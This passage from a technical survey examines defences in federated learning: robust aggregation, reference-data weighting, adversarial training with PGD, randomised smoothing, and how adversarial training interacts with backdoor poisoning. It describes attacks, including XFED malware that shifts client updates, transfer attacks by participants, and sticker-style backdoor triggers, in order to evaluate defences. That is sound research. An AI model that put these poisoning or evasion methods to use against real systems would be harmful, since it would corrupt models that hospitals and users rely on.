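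The choice therefore depends partly on whom the clients trust. Hospitals that have signed a contract with the server's operator may accept that it sees their updates, but millions of phone users have made no such agreement.

### Reference data and learned weights

Comparing updates only with one another fails once most of them are malicious, so much of the work from 2025 and 2026 gives the server something else to compare them with. In FLTrust (2021), an influential early example, the server trains on its own small, clean dataset and weights each client by how closely its update matches the server's in direction.

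*Bant*, by Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, scores updates by their effect instead. The server applies each client's update separately to the current model and measures how much the loss on its reference data falls. Clients whose updates lower the loss share the weight in proportion to the improvement, and a client whose update raises the loss earns no weight in that round. Scores partly carry over from earlier rounds, so an honest client does not lose all its weight after one unlucky batch. The method needs only one honest client. The researchers tested it on heart recordings from five hospitals, using 100 recordings from a public dataset as the reference.

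The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed cases and false alarms. For detecting atrial fibrillation, Bant scored 0.83 without an attack, compared with 0.81 for ordinary training. When three of the five hospitals sent random updates, Bant scored 0.81 and FLTrust scored 0.17. When two hospitals used the "A little is enough" attack, Bant scored 0.77, and the best earlier defence, which included nearest-neighbour mixing, scored 0.59. Bulyan's guarantee did not apply with only five hospitals, since it needs at least seven clients to withstand one attacker.

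*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) goes further, testing with 90 per cent of clients malicious and seven kinds of attack in the same round. The server sends every client a small extra dataset to include in its training. A properly trained model should be more confident on that data than a poisoned one. A classifier trained in advance on simulated honest and malicious clients then decides which clients are malicious. FedGuard outperformed the earlier defences in these tests. But the malicious clients also receive the extra data, and one that trains on it faithfully while planting a backdoor elsewhere might go undetected.

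Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that methods such as FLTrust remain robust when up to about 60 per cent of clients are malicious. The hospital results suggest that this depends on the attack. With three of five clients malicious, FLTrust scored 0.75 when they flipped labels but only 0.17 when they sent random updates.

The main objection to reference data is that federated learning is designed so that the server doesn't need to hold any data. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) grant that reference data helps but say it violates a basic design principle. The objection is weaker when the data is public, as the heart recordings were. A harder problem is that the reference data determines which updates count as good. If it contains no patients with the rare disease, the three hospitals that treat them may again get low scores. EnCAgg avoids server-held data by relying on a few clients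 (at least two) known to be honest and accepting updates that cluster with theirs. This suits a consortium whose operator can vouch for some members.

Another line of work lets training itself set the weights. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, solve for the model and the clients' weights together:

$$\min_{w,\,a}\ \sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k\,\ell_k(w),\qquad \sum_k a_k = 1,\quad 0\le a_k\le t,\quad \text{at most } s \text{ of the } a_k \text{ non-zero}$$

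Here $a_k$ is client $k$'s weight. The limit $s$ forces the server to exclude some clients, and the cap $t$ keeps a few clients from dominating. The method, FedLAW, needs two exchanges with the clients for each training step. With 80 of 200 clients malicious and flipping labels, it reached 70.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the next best method, Bulyan, reached 62.2. But Bulyan's guarantee for 200 clients covers at most 49 attackers, so the comparison shows that FedLAW works where Bulyan has no guarantee. It is weaker evidence of which method is better with 49 or fewer. The operator must still choose $s$, which again means guessing the number of attackers.

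All of these methods examine clients individually, so none of them resolves the conflict with secure aggregation.

### How many malicious clients to expect

The choice of defence depends on the share of malicious clients, but the evidence on that share is poor. Dao and colleagues assume 10 per cent, Parsa and colleagues 10 to 40, Molodtsov and colleagues up to 80, and Jiang and colleagues 90. None of them reports a count from a deployed system. Jiang and colleagues support their figure with a report that over 90 per cent of registered accounts on some mobile systems may be compromised, but a registered account is not necessarily a device that takes part in training.

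Earlier work suggests that an attacker typically needs about 20 per cent of the clients, or 200,000 devices in a system of one million, to lower a model's overall accuracy. Mouri and colleagues consider it impractical to coordinate that many, since the traffic would take substantial resources to maintain and be easy to detect. Breaking into several well-guarded organisations at once would be even harder.

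However, their own attack, XFED, makes this less reassuring, because the attacker must still infect the devices but no longer has to direct them. Malware on each device computes an honest update and shifts it in a harmful direction that the attacker fixed beforehand. It uses the sequence of global models sent out by the server to estimate how far it can shift the update. Although the devices never communicate with each other, the attack got past five robust aggregation rules and three other defences.

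The 20 per cent figure also applies only to attacks on overall accuracy. A backdoor can need a far smaller malicious share, and the repeated attacks in BackFed succeeded with half that figure. For a phone network, it seems reasonable to plan for a malicious share well below 1 per cent, unless someone can register fake clients cheaply. With five attackers in 5,000, the trimmed mean's guarantee has almost no downside, and the obstacle to using it is secure aggregation. In a consortium of ten hospitals, a second compromised member raises the trimmed mean's $\kappa$ from 0.84 to 2.7, and Bulyan's guarantee no longer holds. Such a consortium would gain more from agreeing on a public reference dataset and letting the server see individual updates than from choosing more carefully among the four rules.

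## Defending the trained model with adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool by training it on inputs that fool it. In a federated system, each client alters some of its own data so that the current model gets it wrong, keeps the correct labels, and trains on the result. The clients do this work during training, but the benefit comes later, when someone gives the finished model an altered input.

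### Projected gradient descent

Adversarial training alternates between the inner and outer parts of Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective. For each batch of data, the client looks for changes to the inputs that raise the loss, then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs.

Finding the exact worst change is impractical for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks within the permitted range. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

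1. Start from a random point within the permitted range around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, one pass through steps 2 to 4 is

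$$x^{(s+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(s)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(w;\,x^{(s)},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection. Despite its name, the method climbs the loss (it descends on the negative of the loss).

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A pixel of brightness 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose it starts at 97 and the loss rises with brightness throughout. The first five steps move the pixel to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth would take it to 109, so the projection puts it at 108, where it stays after the seventh.

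The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues alters the input in a single step. It takes less computation than PGD, but it relies on the gradient at the original input, which may no longer point the right way after a change of a few brightness levels. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large limit on the alteration learned to cope with those examples but had no resistance to PGD. With a small limit, the two attacks find similar examples, so training on FGSM is reasonable.

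PGD can also miss the worst change. To see how often this might happen, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. These results are good evidence that PGD is a strong attack, but they do not rule out a stronger one.

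Their adversarially trained MNIST network correctly classified 98.8 per cent of unaltered digits, and 89.3 per cent under their strongest attack. The CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered photographs and 45.8 per cent of altered ones. Ordinary training of the same network gave 95.2 per cent on unaltered photographs, so the defence lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about eight points and still failed on more than half of the altered ones. Small networks did worse, and some that could learn the ordinary task gave every input the same label when trained against PGD.

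The defence also multiplies the computation, because each PGD step needs a gradient, which takes roughly as much work as an ordinary training step. With seven steps, a client computes eight gradients per altered batch instead of one, and with 40 steps it computes 41.

### What each client does

In the federated version, only local training changes. For each batch of $N$ examples, a client runs PGD on $K$ of them against its own copy of the model. It then computes the gradient

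$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_w\,\ell(w;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)\;+\sum_{i=K+1}^{N}\nabla_w\,\ell(w;\,x_i,\,y_i)$$

and takes a step with it, where $\delta_i$ is the change that PGD found for example $i$. With 64 images and $K/N = 0.5$, the model learns from 32 altered images and 32 originals.

Adversarial training works with secure aggregation, unlike the robust rules described above, because it changes nothing on the server. However, the server cannot tell whether a client ran PGD, which matters once some clients are malicious. Even when clients are honest, each one trains against attacks on its own copy of the model. The copies drift apart during local training, so an example that fools one copy is not necessarily the worst case for the merged model.

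### The first study

*FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to combine federated learning with adversarial training. In its simplest tests, 51 honest clients held equal shares of the data and took part in every round. Federated training was nearly as good as central training on MNIST, with robust accuracy of 90.9 per cent against 92.8, and on CIFAR-10, with 35.6 against 38.6. The gap was largest on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, at 69.4 against 80.4.

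A more realistic test used FE-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters from 3,500 people, and treated each person as a client. Three clients took part in each round. PGD took up to 40 steps of 0.01 and could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full brightness range. When half or all of each batch was altered from the start, training was unstable and never converged.

Zizzo and colleagues fixed this with a schedule. Clients altered only 10 per cent of each batch for the first 200 rounds, then 80 per cent for the remaining 2,300. This probably works because the model learns to tell the characters apart before it has to do so under attack. Delaying the switch until round 400 slowed convergence considerably. For the later rounds, they tried proportions from 50 to 90 per cent, and 80 per cent gave the best robust accuracy.

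| Training on FE-MNIST | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated averaging | 82.61% | 0.0% |
| Federated adversarial training, 50% altered after round 200 | 74.81% | 27.68% |
| Federated adversarial training, 80% altered after round 200 | 72.28% | 33.69% |
| Central adversarial training | 82.11% | 37.21% |

Federated adversarial training came within four points of central training on altered inputs but was ten points behind on unaltered ones. Federation may not explain the whole difference, because the central run used a different optimiser, Adam. The instability was not unique to federated learning either, since central training on FE-MNIST also failed to converge without a gentle start.

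The robust accuracy figures in the table are probably too high. When the researchers attacked the FE-MNIST models with 100 PGD steps and 40 random restarts, robust accuracy fell by 10 to 20 per cent, a drop they could not explain. If the drop is in percentage points, the best federated model classified only about 14 to 24 per cent of altered inputs correctly.

### Settings the clients must share

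The schedule came from trial and error, and an operator who cannot see the clients' data has little to experiment with. Zizzo and colleagues doubt that a fine-grained search for good settings is feasible in every federated system, but the operator still has to fix several settings before the first round.

The limit on the attacker matters most, because a model may lose its robustness just beyond it. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a limit of 0.3. It stayed robust at smaller limits, but its accuracy dropped sharply once the limit slightly exceeded 0.3. Very large limits are meaningless, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey.

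The choice of attack depends on what the clients can compute. *SAFE* (2026), a system for classifying brain signals, uses FGSM because its clients have limited computing power, but this is safe only if the limit on input changes is small. *Novel Methods for Catheter and Guidewire Segmentation in X-ray Fluoroscopy* (2026) uses PGD to train a model that traces surgical instruments in X-ray video. It reports better robustness and faster convergence than virtual adversarial training, which uses input changes that shift the model's output rather than ones that raise its loss.

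Text needs a different kind of attack because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a small amount. In *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (2026), a second model, called a noise generator, alters the numerical representation of each sentence. The clients can train one generator together or keep one each, and the paper compares the two arrangements with ten clients whose data is very uneven.

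Clients also have to agree on how long to train between rounds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, found that convergence was extremely slow with two passes over the local data per round. It was also slow with twenty, possibly because clients overfitted to their own data, and the researchers settled on five.

Not every client can handle the extra computation. One option is for only the better-equipped clients to run PGD while the others train normally. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that passes robustness from the better-equipped clients to the others through batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network.

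### Why uneven data does more damage

Suppose one client has 450 pictures of cats and 50 of dogs, and another has the reverse. Ordinary training already biases the first client's model toward cats and the second's toward dogs. PGD then alters each client's pictures to fool its biased model, so the first client trains mostly on altered cats and the second mostly on altered dogs. Altered pictures are harder to learn than originals and take more passes to fit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this makes each client's model more biased than ordinary training would, and that the average of these models fits neither client's data well.

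*Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (2023) supports this account. It found that clients' models drifted further apart as the attack used in training became stronger. A defender with uneven data therefore cannot simply increase the strength of PGD to get a more robust model.

Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how large the damage can be. They divided the data among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and let the attacker change each pixel by at most 0.031, or about 8 on the 255-step scale. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

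| Training method | Clean, even data | Robust, even data | Clean, uneven data | Robust, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.80% | 1.06% | 61.10% | 2.67% |
| Standard adversarial training | 58.75% | 26.11% | 15.27% | 13.00% |
| TRADES | 68.58% | 25.49% | 46.30% | 22.05% |
| DBFAT | 72.21% | 29.03% | 52.24% | 27.02% |

Uneven data reduced clean accuracy by 18 points under ordinary training and by 43 points under standard adversarial training, which left the adversarially trained model barely above guessing. The drop was smaller in another comparison in the same paper, where uneven data lowered the accuracy of standard adversarial training from 58.0 to 46.8 per cent.

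TRADES, an older method, did much better because it trains on the original inputs and separately penalises the model for answering differently on the altered ones. DBFAT, which Zhang and colleagues propose, goes further in two ways. The first is to give more weight to examples near the model's decision boundary. The client counts how many PGD steps $d_i$ it takes to make the model misclassify example $i$, and sets the weight to

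$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

For four examples that need 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps, the weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. DBFAT also uses the merged model as a guide, since it has learned from many clients and is less biased than any local one. The client's loss is

$$\rho\cdot\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)+\beta\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+\delta)\,\big\|\,f^{\mathrm{glo}}(x)\big)$$

where CE is the usual classification loss and KL measures how far the client's predictions on the altered input are from the merged model's predictions on the original. A higher $\beta$ puts more emphasis on agreeing with the merged model.

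Removing the weights lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.7 points, and removing the guidance lowered it by 1.1. The effect of the weights is surprisingly large, since the formula gives similar weights to examples that need very different numbers of steps. In a batch of 64 examples that need 10 steps on average, an example that needs one step gets a weight of 0.998 and one that needs 20 gets 0.969.

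Even DBFAT leaves most altered images misclassified. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, its robust accuracy on uneven data was 21.2 per cent.

### Sylva and Lorica

Another response to uneven data is to let clients' models differ. Sylva, presented at the security conference CCS in 2025, lets clients share most of a model but keep a personal classifier, the final part that turns the model's internal features into a label. *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes Sylva's successor.

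Both systems start from a large image model already trained on general pictures. The clients freeze its original parameters and train small added matrices (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). They send only those matrices to the server, which merges them, and keep their own classifiers. The idea is that all clients can share what they learn about resisting altered pixels, but the mix of classes differs from client to client. Lorica also gives rare classes more weight in the loss and sends each client a second merged model built from clients with similar updates.

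After this adversarial phase, each client retrains a few layers on unaltered data to recover clean accuracy and freezes the rest to preserve robustness. Sylva chooses the layers to retrain by measuring losses layer by layer, which is slow. Lorica instead trains one switch per layer to indicate whether that layer can change without much harm.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 15 honest clients and a mid-sized model.

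| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging with standard adversarial training | 39.25% | 42.50% |
| DBFAT | 53.56% | 44.94% |
| Sylva | 59.03% | 55.03% |
| Lorica | 60.83% | 57.52% |

Qi and colleagues report that Lorica achieved relative gains of up to 35.3 per cent in robustness and 55.0 per cent in clean accuracy over standard adversarial training, the weakest method in the comparison. Its gain over Sylva was about two percentage points on each measure.

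In the first row of the table, the model was more accurate on attacked inputs than on unaltered ones. A good attack should never raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same method scored 12.45 per cent on clean inputs and 25.27 per cent under PGD. The attack in these tests was therefore not close to the worst case for that method, and possibly not for the others either. The paper also gives no limit for the perturbations, so its robust accuracy is not comparable with that of Zhang and colleagues.

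The data was also only mildly uneven. Researchers commonly divide each class among clients at random using a Dirichlet distribution, in which a lower parameter gives more uneven data. Zhang and colleagues used 0.5, while Qi and colleagues used 10 in their main tests and went no lower than 3. Lorica's lead over the other methods grew as the data became more uneven within that range, but the data in a consortium where some members lack whole classes is well outside it.

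The savings in computation are easier to accept. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer used in self-driving cars, full adversarial training of the largest model took about 40 minutes per pass over the local data. With five passes per round and 50 rounds, training would take about a week. Lorica reduced each pass to 23 minutes. On a fast desktop graphics card, it also cut the time to upload an update from 49.9 seconds to 0.8.

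Its experiments also show the trade-off in stronger training. When the researchers raised the strength of PGD from 3 to 15 (apparently the number of steps), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 50.7 to 59.1 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 61.5 to 57.4 per cent.

### Guarantees from random noise

The robustness figures above come from running an attack and counting the model's mistakes, so a better attack may lower them. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee instead. To classify an image, the system makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority.

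Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the leading class wins a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, and the runner-up wins $p_B$. The answer then stays the same for every change whose total length is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius $R$ is 0.32.

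That is a small radius. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, so a change of length 0.32, spread evenly, moves each value by about 1.5 steps out of 255. The usual limit of 8 steps per value allows a change of length up to 1.74. A smoothed model can therefore have a valid guarantee and still be vulnerable to many of the changes that adversarial training is meant to withstand. Adding more noise widens the radius but makes the model classify fewer images correctly.

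The guarantee also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to estimate the true shares by sampling. In *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) ran the model on 100 noisy copies of each image to choose the class and another 100,000 to bound its share, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a false guarantee. With $\sigma=0.25$, those settings can certify a radius of at most about 0.95, even if all 100,000 copies agree. An operator might certify a sample of test images this way before release, but a phone could not do it for every photograph.

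Smoothing works badly unless the underlying model can handle noisy inputs, and federated training can prepare the model for them. In *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Goldhahn and colleagues (2021) had each client run PGD against the smoothed version of its model, then train on the altered images with noise added. They simulated 1,000 devices, 100 of which took part in each round. The share of images that the merged model classified correctly with a guarantee was only slightly lower than with central training. Adversarial training without smoothing gave far weaker guarantees.

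Uneven data made almost no difference in those tests, which seems to contradict the findings on ordinary adversarial training. But in the uneven case, half of each device's data came from one class and the other half from all the rest. Every device could still learn about every class, so this test was much easier than one in which some devices have no examples of a class.

Alfarra and colleagues used a method that needs less computation, in which clients add noise to their training images instead of running PGD. They also certified models against rotation and shifting by randomising the angle or position rather than the brightness. When they divided the data among only four clients, each could train a robust model alone. With 10 or 20 clients, each had less data, and federated training improved certified accuracy by over 20 per cent.

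They also tested clients that ignored robustness during federated training and added noise or rotations only in a few final passes over their own data. This gave a large improvement, and for small amounts of noise or rotation it worked better than having each client do robust training alone. It could suit a network whose members want protection against different changes, or whose devices cannot run robust training in every round. However, the researchers divided the data at random, so the clients had similar data.

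### Attacks by other participants

A client can follow the training protocol and attack afterwards, using its own copy of the model to craft an altered input that it sends to someone else. Kim and colleagues give the example of a spammer who joins the federation, receives a spam filter, and rewrites messages on their own computer until they get past it. Neither the server nor any robust aggregation rule can detect this, because the spammer's updates are honest.

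Kim and colleagues tested how well such attacks carry over between 40 clients with uneven data and no adversarial training. They compared federated averaging with local training, in which each client trains its own model and shares nothing, and with FedEM, a compromise in which clients jointly train several component models and each combines them in its own proportions. The outside attacker in the table had to train a substitute model.

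| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack by a participant | Accuracy under attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Federated averaging | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Local | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| CelebA (faces) | Federated averaging | 78% | 0% | 13% |
| CelebA (faces) | Local | 61% | 37% | 34% |
| CelebA (faces) | FedEM | 81% | 13% | 26% |

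With one shared model, the participant has an exact copy of the victim's model, so the attack always works. Local models differ enough that an attack on one rarely works on another, but on CIFAR-10 these models are wrong most of the time even without an attack. FedEM loses 17 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in exchange for modest protection, but it loses none on CelebA.

Adversarial training alone helped less against participants than against outsiders. Kim and colleagues therefore combined it with FedEM in a method called pFedDef, which raised accuracy under attack by participants by at least 60 per cent relative to federated adversarial training. (A rise from 25 to 40 per cent would be a gain of that size.)

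Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, examine when an example built on one client's model fools another's. Their attacker may be a current or former client, and one is enough however large the system is. The clients use FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that penalises local models for straying from the merged one. If $w_A$ and $w_V$ are the attacker's and the victim's parameters, then for an altered input $x'$

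$$\big|\ell(w_A;x',y)-\ell(w_V;x',y)\big|\;\le\;\iota\,\lVert w_A-w_V\rVert$$

where $\iota$ limits how fast the loss can change with the parameters. Both clients start each round from the same merged model, so their parameters differ only through local training. The proof bounds that difference by a quantity that grows with the difference between the two clients' class proportions. An attacker whose data resembles the victim's should therefore have more success.

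The theorem shows that clients with similar data are exposed, but a large bound does not mean that an attack on a client with unusual data will fail. The theorem also accounts only for how often each class occurs, so it does not distinguish between two hospitals with the same mix of diseases but different scanners. In the experiments, the gap in loss widened as class proportions diverged, but the correlation was moderate, at a little over 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other.

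The accuracy figures show that uneven data offers little protection. The table gives results for one network, VGG11, under one of the four attacks tested, with changes to each pixel value limited to 8 out of 255. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. The last column gives the accuracy after adding a filter that splits each image into components and learns to weaken those that attacks exploit.

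| Data | Undefended: clean / attacked | Adversarial training: clean / attacked | With filter: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even | 94.5% / under 1% | 93.5% / 81.6% | 92.6% / 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 87.0% / under 1% | 86.1% / 47.5% | 83.6% / 52.6% |
| SVHN, even | 97.8% / under 1% | 95.7% / 43.1% | 95.7% / 48.7% |
| SVHN, uneven | 95.3% / under 1% | 93.6% / 27.6% | 94.1% / 29.0% |

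Undefended clients failed almost completely even when their data differed, whereas FedEM clients in the earlier study kept some accuracy. FedProx is designed to keep the clients' models close together, which probably explains part of the difference, and the 2026 attacks were also designed to transfer between models. Personal models seem to protect clients only if the models differ from one another.

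On CIFAR-10, uneven data cut the accuracy of adversarially trained models under attack from 81.6 to 47.5 per cent, even though the theorem implies that it should weaken these attacks. Its harm to adversarial training therefore far outweighed any protection from having different models.

The 81.6 per cent is also much higher than anything Zhang and colleagues measured, mainly because the attacker did not have the victim's exact model. Mądry and colleagues found a similar gap. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0 per cent when the attacker ran seven PGD steps on the network itself, 64.2 when the examples came from a separately trained robust copy, and 86.0 when they came from an ordinarily trained one. Xiong and colleagues do not say whether their attacker's model was adversarially trained. In a real federation it would be, because participants receive the robust model. A defender whose clients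 all use one merged model should therefore judge robustness by accuracy under direct attack.

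## What each defence does against the other attack

Robust aggregation gives a model no resistance to altered inputs, because at best it produces the model that the honest clients would have trained without an attacker. Adversarial training almost completely removes some backdoors planted by poisoning but makes others much more effective. The evidence for this comes from central training, where one defender holds all the data and runs every training step. Only part of that evidence applies to federated learning.

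### Robust aggregation against altered inputs

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A robust aggregation rule aims for the average of the honest clients' updates.
2. A rule that hit this average exactly in every round would produce the model that the honest clients would have trained by themselves with plain averaging.
3. Ordinary training produces models with almost no robust accuracy.
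4. So if the honest clients train in the ordinary way, even a perfect rule produces a model with almost no robust accuracy.

Premise 3 has strong support. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that scored 94.2 per cent on unaltered photographs and 0.0 per cent under a 20-step PGD attack. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) measured accuracy under attack of 0 per cent on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.1 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Ordinary federated averaging also scored 0.0 per cent in the FE-MNIST tests described above.

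Tao and colleagues analyse a simple model that shows why. Each input has one strong feature, which averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 30,000 weak features, which average only +0.01 and −0.01. Every feature also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1/3. The most accurate classifier for unaltered inputs gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of 0.01, and is almost never wrong. But an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.02 towards the wrong class reverses the weak features' averages and cuts accuracy to about 0.1 per cent. The same attack lowers the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the weak features from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent. Ordinary training moves every honest client towards the fragile classifier, so an aggregation rule that excludes every malicious client still returns a fragile model.

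Premise 2 describes an ideal, and real rules miss the honest average, sometimes by a lot. Their guarantees limit only the size of this error, so it could happen to make the model more robust, but an attacker who can influence its direction has no reason to choose a helpful one. An operator can check for such an effect by running PGD on the finished model.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on the attack and its limit. Under FGSM, which is weaker than PGD, Weng and colleagues' ordinary networks still correctly classified 4 per cent of the altered images from MNIST, 22 per cent from CIFAR-10 and 11 per cent from ImageNet. In the example above, a shift of 0.005 per feature would hardly matter.

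A good aggregation rule does not itself make the model robust to altered inputs, but if the honest clients run adversarial training, it helps preserve the robustness they create. It does so even when a client tries to weaken the model before attacking it.

### Conflicting results on backdoors

Three sets of experiments with adversarial training on backdoored data produced results that seem to conflict. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, found that adversarial training removed the backdoor, while Weng and colleagues found that it made the backdoor stronger. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, obtained both results by varying the trigger and the kind of adversarial training.

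The last column of the table gives the share of triggered images that the model assigned to the attacker's class, after ordinary training and then after adversarial training.

| Study and data | Trigger | Labels on poisoned images | Changes used in adversarial training | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum, MNIST | Faint X, at most 0.3 per pixel | Wrong | PGD, up to 0.3 per pixel | 100% → 0–5% |
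| Weng and colleagues, MNIST | Sticker of 3 × 3 pixels | Correct | PGD, up to 0.3 per pixel | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| Weng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Sticker of 3 × 3 pixels | Correct | PGD, up to 8/255 | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| Weng and colleagues, ImageNet | Sticker of 21 × 21 pixels | Correct | PGD, up to 8/255 | 3.9% → 65.4% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Faint Hello Kitty picture over the whole image | Wrong | PGD, up to 4/255 | 98.5% → 4.6% |
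| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard of 3 × 3 pixels | Wrong | PGD, up to 2/255, plus small shifts in pixel positions | 100% → 2.6% |

### Why the faint X failed

Manoj and Blum drew the X on digits from other classes, labelled them all 0, and added enough of them to make up 5 to 30 per cent of the training set. The X was faint enough to fall within the limit that PGD used in training.

When the training data contains a clean 7 and a copy of it with the X, labelled 0, ordinary training can fit both labels by associating the X with 0. Adversarial training requires the model to classify as 7 every image that differs from the original by at most 0.3 per pixel, which includes the copy with the X. The model therefore cannot fit both labels, and it mostly failed to fit the false ones. Its error on the training set, measured against the labels it was given, rose from 2 per cent without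 poison to 7 per cent with 5 per cent poison and 33 per cent with 30 per cent poison. These figures are close to what would result if its output differed from the given label on every poisoned image and hardly any others. Its error on clean test digits never exceeded 6 per cent.

The same conflict can also reveal poisoning. The model's error on altered training images rose from 9 per cent without poison to 41 per cent at the highest dose. After ordinary training, this error was 100 per cent with or without poison, so it could not reveal an attack. Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough data, a defender who can minimise the worst-case loss either obtains a model without the backdoor or can tell that the training set is corrupt. The proof assumes that the defender knows which triggers are possible, which is a strong assumption in practice.

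A related guarantee covers poisons that alter images slightly but keep their correct labels. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that for any model $f$

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D})\;\le\;\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{adv}}(f,\widehat{\mathcal{D}})$$

The left side is the average loss on the original data $\mathcal{D}$. The right side is the average worst-case loss on the poisoned data $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}$, which adversarial training is meant to minimise. If the attacker moved each image by at most $\epsilon$, the original lies within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned version. A model that has low loss everywhere within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned version therefore has low loss on the original too. If the defender's limit is smaller than the attacker's, the inequality can fail.

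Their experiments fit the theorem well. They poisoned CIFAR-10 in six ways with a limit of 8/255, and ordinary training reached only 9 to 61 per cent accuracy on clean test images, depending on the poison. Adversarial training reached 83 to 87 per cent, about the same as the 85 per cent it reached when trained on clean data. Adding random noise of the same size instead barely helped. When no data is poisoned, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by more than nine points.

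### Why the stickers succeeded

Weng and colleagues put their stickers only on images that already belonged to the attacker's chosen class, so a model can learn to associate the sticker with that class without contradicting any label. The sticker also presumably changes its few pixels by far more than PGD is allowed to, so PGD cannot erase it during training. PGD does disrupt many of the faint patterns an ordinary model relies on, which leaves the sticker as one of the most reliable signals.

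Their own explanation is similar. They mapped which pixels most influenced each network's predictions and found that the adversarially trained network relied more on large features that people would recognise. A model that relies on strong features can easily learn a sticker. But the effectiveness of a less visible trigger, which removed the blue from a small region, also rose on CIFAR-10, from 33.5 to 72.4 per cent, so human-visible features are probably not the whole explanation.

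A model that is robust to altered inputs can still have a backdoor. The CIFAR-10 model with the sticker backdoor had a robust accuracy of 48.9 per cent, which is respectable for that dataset. It would have passed an ordinary test with adversarial examples, even though the trigger worked 99.9 per cent of the time. Provable robustness did not prevent backdoors either. With only 0.5 per cent of the data poisoned, backdoor success rose from 81.8 to 100 per cent when the model was trained with interval bound propagation, a method that certifies robustness to small changes.

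*On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng et al., 2020) describes a general trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. Its NeurIPS meta-review favoured a narrower claim, that adversarially robust models more readily learn triggers that agree with the labels, and this fits the later evidence better. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) still summarises this literature as finding that models robust to certain adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors, but this holds only for some triggers.

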